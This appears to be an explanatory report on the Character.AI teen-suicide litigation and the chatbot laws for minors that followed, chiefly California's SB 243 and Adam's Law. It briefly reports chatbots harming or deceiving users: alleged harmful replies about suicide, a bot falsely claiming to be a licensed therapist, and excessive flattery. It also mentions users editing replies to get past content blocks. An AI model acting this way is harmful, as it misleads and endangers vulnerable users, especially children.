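Character.AI asked Conway for permission to appeal immediately. Defendants usually have to wait until a case ends, but a judge can make an exception for a debatable legal question whose answer might shorten the case. Garcia's side replied that the speech question might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential" but that answering it would do little to move the case forward, according to Mealey's *Family* (2025). Conway refused in July. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports that she did so because the case would continue even if the appeal court reversed her, and because that court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations to answer the question.

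The January 2026 settlement ended the case before the companies could raise the defence again with evidence. Robertson had written that the two sides would debate the similarities to games as the case proceeded, but no court ruled on the question. The order remains one trial judge's preliminary view, which other judges need not follow. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman warned that such early wins could give plaintiffs "false hope". In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) says Conway "punted" and argues that many chatbot outputs are protected.

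Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found in July 2026 that courts had still given no definitive guidance on the question, and no later ruling appears to have done so. The question is now before judges in at least two cases about general-purpose chatbots. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that in one of them, the widow suing over the Florida State University shooting is opposing OpenAI's First Amendment defence.

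The other case concerns a Florida man who killed himself after using Google's chatbot, Gemini. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) describes Google's argument that the plaintiffs cannot base an injury claim on words and ideas exchanged with a chatbot, or on Google's "editorial judgments" about when Gemini should refuse to respond. If the judge accepts the argument about editorial judgments, a company could defend missing safeguards as protected speech, including some that Conway would probably have treated as design defects.

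## What limits on chatbots for minors followed the lawsuits?

Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. California passed a law on companion chatbots that autumn and a much stricter one in September 2026. Other states have adopted their own rules, and members of Congress have introduced several competing bills. Robertson expected opponents to challenge such rules in court under the First Amendment, but nobody appears to have sued over a chatbot law so far.

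### Character.AI's own changes

The company's first changes let teenagers keep using the service. In her December 2024 article for The Verge, Robertson reported that the new model for under-18s had "more conservative" limits, especially on romance, and that the company was trying to block prompts meant to draw out inappropriate replies. If the system detected talk of suicide or self-harm, a pop-up would direct the user to a crisis line. Another notice would appear after an hour-long session. Minors could no longer edit a bot's replies, which had let users add content the company might otherwise block.

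Robertson's March 2025 article covered Parental Insights, which let teenagers send their parents reports on their activity. But the site relied on users to state their own age, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be an adult could presumably get the adult model.

Character.AI went much further on 29 October 2025, when it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then they could chat for two hours a day, a limit that would shrink over the following weeks. They could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters.

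A ban like this works only if the company can tell who is under 18. Character.AI promised a new age-assurance system that would sort users into age brackets. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Nolan that the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect users' privacy. She also worried about how suddenly losing the bots would affect teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on them, and pointed out that the design features that encourage dependence would remain for adults.

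Some of Character.AI's critics thought a ban was the wrong remedy. The digital-rights group Public Knowledge argues in *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* that a safer version for minors is better than shutting them out. Character.AI took that approach in December 2024 but abandoned it within a year.

In May 2026, after the ban, Pennsylvania announced a suit alleging that Character.AI had falsely presented a chatbot as a licensed mental-health professional, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a report by the Washington technology think tank ITIF. Robertson had found a "Therapist" bot claiming to be a licensed professional in December 2024.

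### The FTC's questions

In September 2025 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Lauren Feiner, not Robertson, covered the inquiry for The Verge. The agency asked how the companies make money from user engagement, develop and approve characters, and test for harm before and after release. It also asked how they enforce age limits and handle personal information from conversations.

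The families' lawyers would like answers to many of the same questions, because their cases depend on what the companies knew and decided when they designed their products. But the companies send their answers to the agency, which ordered the information for a study. The agency would have to bring a case to fine a company or make it change a product.

The inquiry may still have had some effect. When Character.AI announced its ban the following month, it cited regulators' questions about what teenagers might see in its chats.

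### SB 243, California's first law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which Emma Roth and Hayden Field covered for The Verge, on 13 October 2025.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what a system can do rather than its intended purpose, so a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT could qualify. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), from the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, warns that companies may struggle to tell which of their products the law covers.

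SB 243 exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations or technical assistance. It also exempts video-game characters that talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as self-harm or sex, and stand-alone voice assistants that don't form a continuing relationship with the user. The law's duties fall on whoever makes the platform available in California, so a user who designs a character has none, and the company can't avoid its own by saying that a user designed the character.

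Some duties protect all users. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must say clearly that the chatbot is not human. It must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. The company may not let a companion chatbot engage with users without a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

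Megan Garcia campaigned for the bill. In *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, a press release from the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, she says California has "ensured" that a companion chatbot cannot speak to a child about suicide. The bill's requirement is weaker than that, because it requires companies to have a protocol, and a chatbot can still produce harmful replies when a company has one. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT produced such replies despite its crisis referrals.

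SB 243 gave companies three duties towards users they knew were minors. Companies had to tell them they were talking to AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling minors to engage in sexual conduct. The reminder was a weak requirement, since Character.AI had announced an hourly notice ten months before Newsom signed the law. Limiting the duties to known minors was a bigger weakness because it gave companies a reason not to find out their users' ages.

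From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The law requires only the number of crisis referrals and a description of the company's protocols, though Padilla's office describes this as reporting on the connection between chatbot use and suicidal thoughts. The reports won't show whether a high number of referrals means that many users are in distress or that the company is good at detecting distress.

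SB 243 gets most of its force from its private right of action, which lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Plaintiffs have to show that the violation caused their injury, but they don't have to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product, which has been one of the main disputes in the lawsuits.

### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

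In her May 2025 article on the Garcia ruling, Robertson mentioned another California proposal, the LEAD bill (AB 1064). It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the bots were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges.

Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* that several industry groups dropped their opposition to SB 243 after winning changes to it, and backed it as the milder of the two bills. The child-safety groups Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support days before the final vote, after legislators removed independent audits and added the exemptions for video games and smart speakers. The pediatricians warned that the bill could become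 "an empty gesture" that misled parents into thinking their children were safe. Padilla replied that a bill can't protect anyone until it passes and the governor signs it.

Industry groups said AB 1064 was far too broad. The Chamber of Progress, which Google, Apple and Amazon help fund, argued that almost any AI tool would meet the bill's definition of a companion. Another trade group, CCIA, objected to a restriction on bots that put "validation of the user's beliefs" ahead of accuracy. It considered the restriction too subjective for companies to follow without risking many lawsuits.

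Newsom vetoed AB 1064. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) quotes his veto message, in which he called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but said its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. He also argued that teenagers need to learn how to use AI safely.

His concern about a ban was reasonable. A language model can produce so many different replies that some will foreseeably be harmful, however well the company trains it. A company that took "not foreseeably capable" literally would probably have excluded minors. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said she wanted chatbots for children to be "safe by design", but companies can't learn how to build a safer chatbot from a test that no current system could be relied on to pass.

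### Adam's Law

Newsom had promised to work on a new bill in 2026. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The two stopped pursuing it after other advocates objected to bypassing the legislature. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and fellow legislator Buffy Wicks then built on the proposal in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine.

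The law passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). The law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. Its name and OpenAI's interest in it suggest that everyone involved expects it to cover ChatGPT.

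The law covers many of the same harms as AB 1064 but drops the test that Newsom rejected. A company that lets minors use its chatbot must take "reasonable measures" to stop the bot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks or using excessive flattery. The bot also may not discourage a child from taking a health or safety concern to a suitable adult. Several of these behaviors match what families alleged about Character.AI and ChatGPT. A company can comply even if its bot sometimes fails, as long as its precautions were reasonable.

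The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) also sets default limits for minors, which only a parent can change:

- one hour for a continuous session and two hours a day in total
- no push notifications
- no lasting memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17.

When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the text requires the company to either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis helpline. This is looser than Lecher's description, which says companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant chats for at least three years. Those records could help families in court, where chat logs are often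 the main evidence.

Legislators softened this bill too. The version the Assembly committee analysed in July required yearly audits and would have let families seek punitive damages, which punish a company beyond compensating the victim. The final law requires an audit every two years, exempts companies with revenue under $500 million until 2032, and does not list punitive damages among the remedies. But it restores the independent audits that were dropped from SB 243. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

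Families get a narrower right to sue than under SB 243. They must show actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. There is no $1,000 minimum for damages.

Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's three duties towards known minors, possibly because TechNet, an industry group, had complained that the two laws overlapped. The text gives no date for the deletion, so it appears to take effect on 1 January 2027, when most California laws passed in 2026 begin. The replacement duties start six months later. If that reading is right, California will not require break reminders for minors in the first half of 2027, and only the general rules will apply.

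| Date | What changes in California |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect, except for annual reports |
| 1 January 2027 (apparently) | SB 243's duties towards known minors end; the age rule in Adam's Law begins |
| 1 July 2027 | SB 243's annual reports begin, as do the default limits, crisis rules and advertising limits in Adam's Law |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the attorney general to set up a public complaints system |
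| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for larger companies' first audits of existing chatbots |

### The dispute over age checks

SB 243's protections for minors depend on whether a company knows a user is a minor. Adam's Law addresses this by requiring companies to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. To determine age, companies must first use a signal that a separate California law requires operating systems and app stores to provide. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, a company that receives the signal counts as knowing the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal.

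The signal gives the company an age range rather than an identity document, which addresses part of the privacy objection. ITIF opposes age checks for all users because identity checks are intrusive and some adults have no government ID. It prefers an optional flag that parents set once on a child's device. California's signal works similarly but is mandatory for companies.

Companies can also estimate age from behaviour. OpenAI looks at how long a ChatGPT account has existed and when its owner is usually active, and places suspected minors in a filtered version. Adults placed there by mistake have to take a selfie to leave it. Every such method mistakes some adults for minors and some minors for adults, and a stricter setting that catches more teenagers also inconveniences more adults.

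The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a company may also have to analyse and store intimate conversations to detect suicidal thoughts as SB 243 requires. This intrusion on privacy is harder to avoid than the one from age checks, because a system must detect a crisis before it can refer the user to a crisis line.

ITIF also objects to time limits and to treating flattery as a danger in itself, and would leave both to parents. Adam's Law lets parents change the time limits. But a child whose account is not linked to a parent's must keep the defaults, and a teenager with an absent or hostile parent cannot change them alone.

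### Other states and Congress

New York acted before California. Its 2025 law requires companion chatbots to tell all users, not only minors, that they are talking to AI, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. In June 2026, its legislators passed a bill to bar companion chatbots for under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Despite the headline, the bill still had to go to the governor before it could become law.

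ITIF lists Oregon, Georgia, Idaho, Nebraska, New Hampshire, Washington and Iowa as other states that have taken up crisis referrals. It counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026.

Companies have tried to shape these laws. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that they have sought wording that exempts some of their main products. In *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill*, The Tech Oversight Project says Google lobbyists wrote Colorado's HB26-1263, which passed in May 2026. The group campaigns against the industry, so its claim needs some caution, but McQue's reporting is consistent with it. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter died by suicide after using a chatbot, urged the governor to veto the bill because she thought it let companies decide which protections were "technically feasible".

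In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, which would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. Public Knowledge argues that the bill's definition covers any chatbot whose replies the developer has not fully scripted, so it would also shut teenagers out of homework tools. Newsom objected to AB 1064 on similar grounds. ITIF still listed the GUARD Act as a proposal in August 2026.

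The House of Representatives took a milder approach. It passed a package of child-safety measures on 29 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). ITIF says the package includes crisis referrals for chatbot users and public guidance on using chatbots responsibly. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, some about chatbots, and that several senators called the House package "toothless".

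### Has anyone challenged these laws?

The First Amendment fights Robertson expected have happened over social media laws but, as of early December 2026, apparently not over chatbot laws. NetChoice, the technology trade group, sued New York on 13 November 2026 over a law requiring warning labels on social media. Writing for the group in *NetChoice Sues New York*, Foster (2026) argues that New York is forcing websites to deliver the state's messages. NetChoice was also suing that month over New York's SAFE for Kids Act, according to Dickerson (2026) in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*.

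One reason may be that large companies can accept the laws passed so far. In ZwillGen's *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* (2026), Kandi Parsons, a lawyer at the firm, says companies generally prefer their competitors to face the same requirements. She expects challenges if states pass more restrictive AI laws. Timing also matters because most of Adam's Law does not apply until July 2027.

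Supporters of regulation think they would win in court. America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) argues that states may require age verification and disclosures, partly because a chatbot, unlike a library, can encourage a child to fall in love with it. The Supreme Court has allowed age checks for pornography, but most chatbot conversations are not pornographic, so that ruling only partly settles whether states may require age checks for chatbots.

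The rules on flattery and romantic interest in Adam's Law look the most vulnerable in court, because they restrict what a chatbot may say. The limits on session length and notifications are easier to defend as rules about design. SB 243's warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors could be at risk if NetChoice wins its case over warning labels, because both are messages the state requires companies to display.
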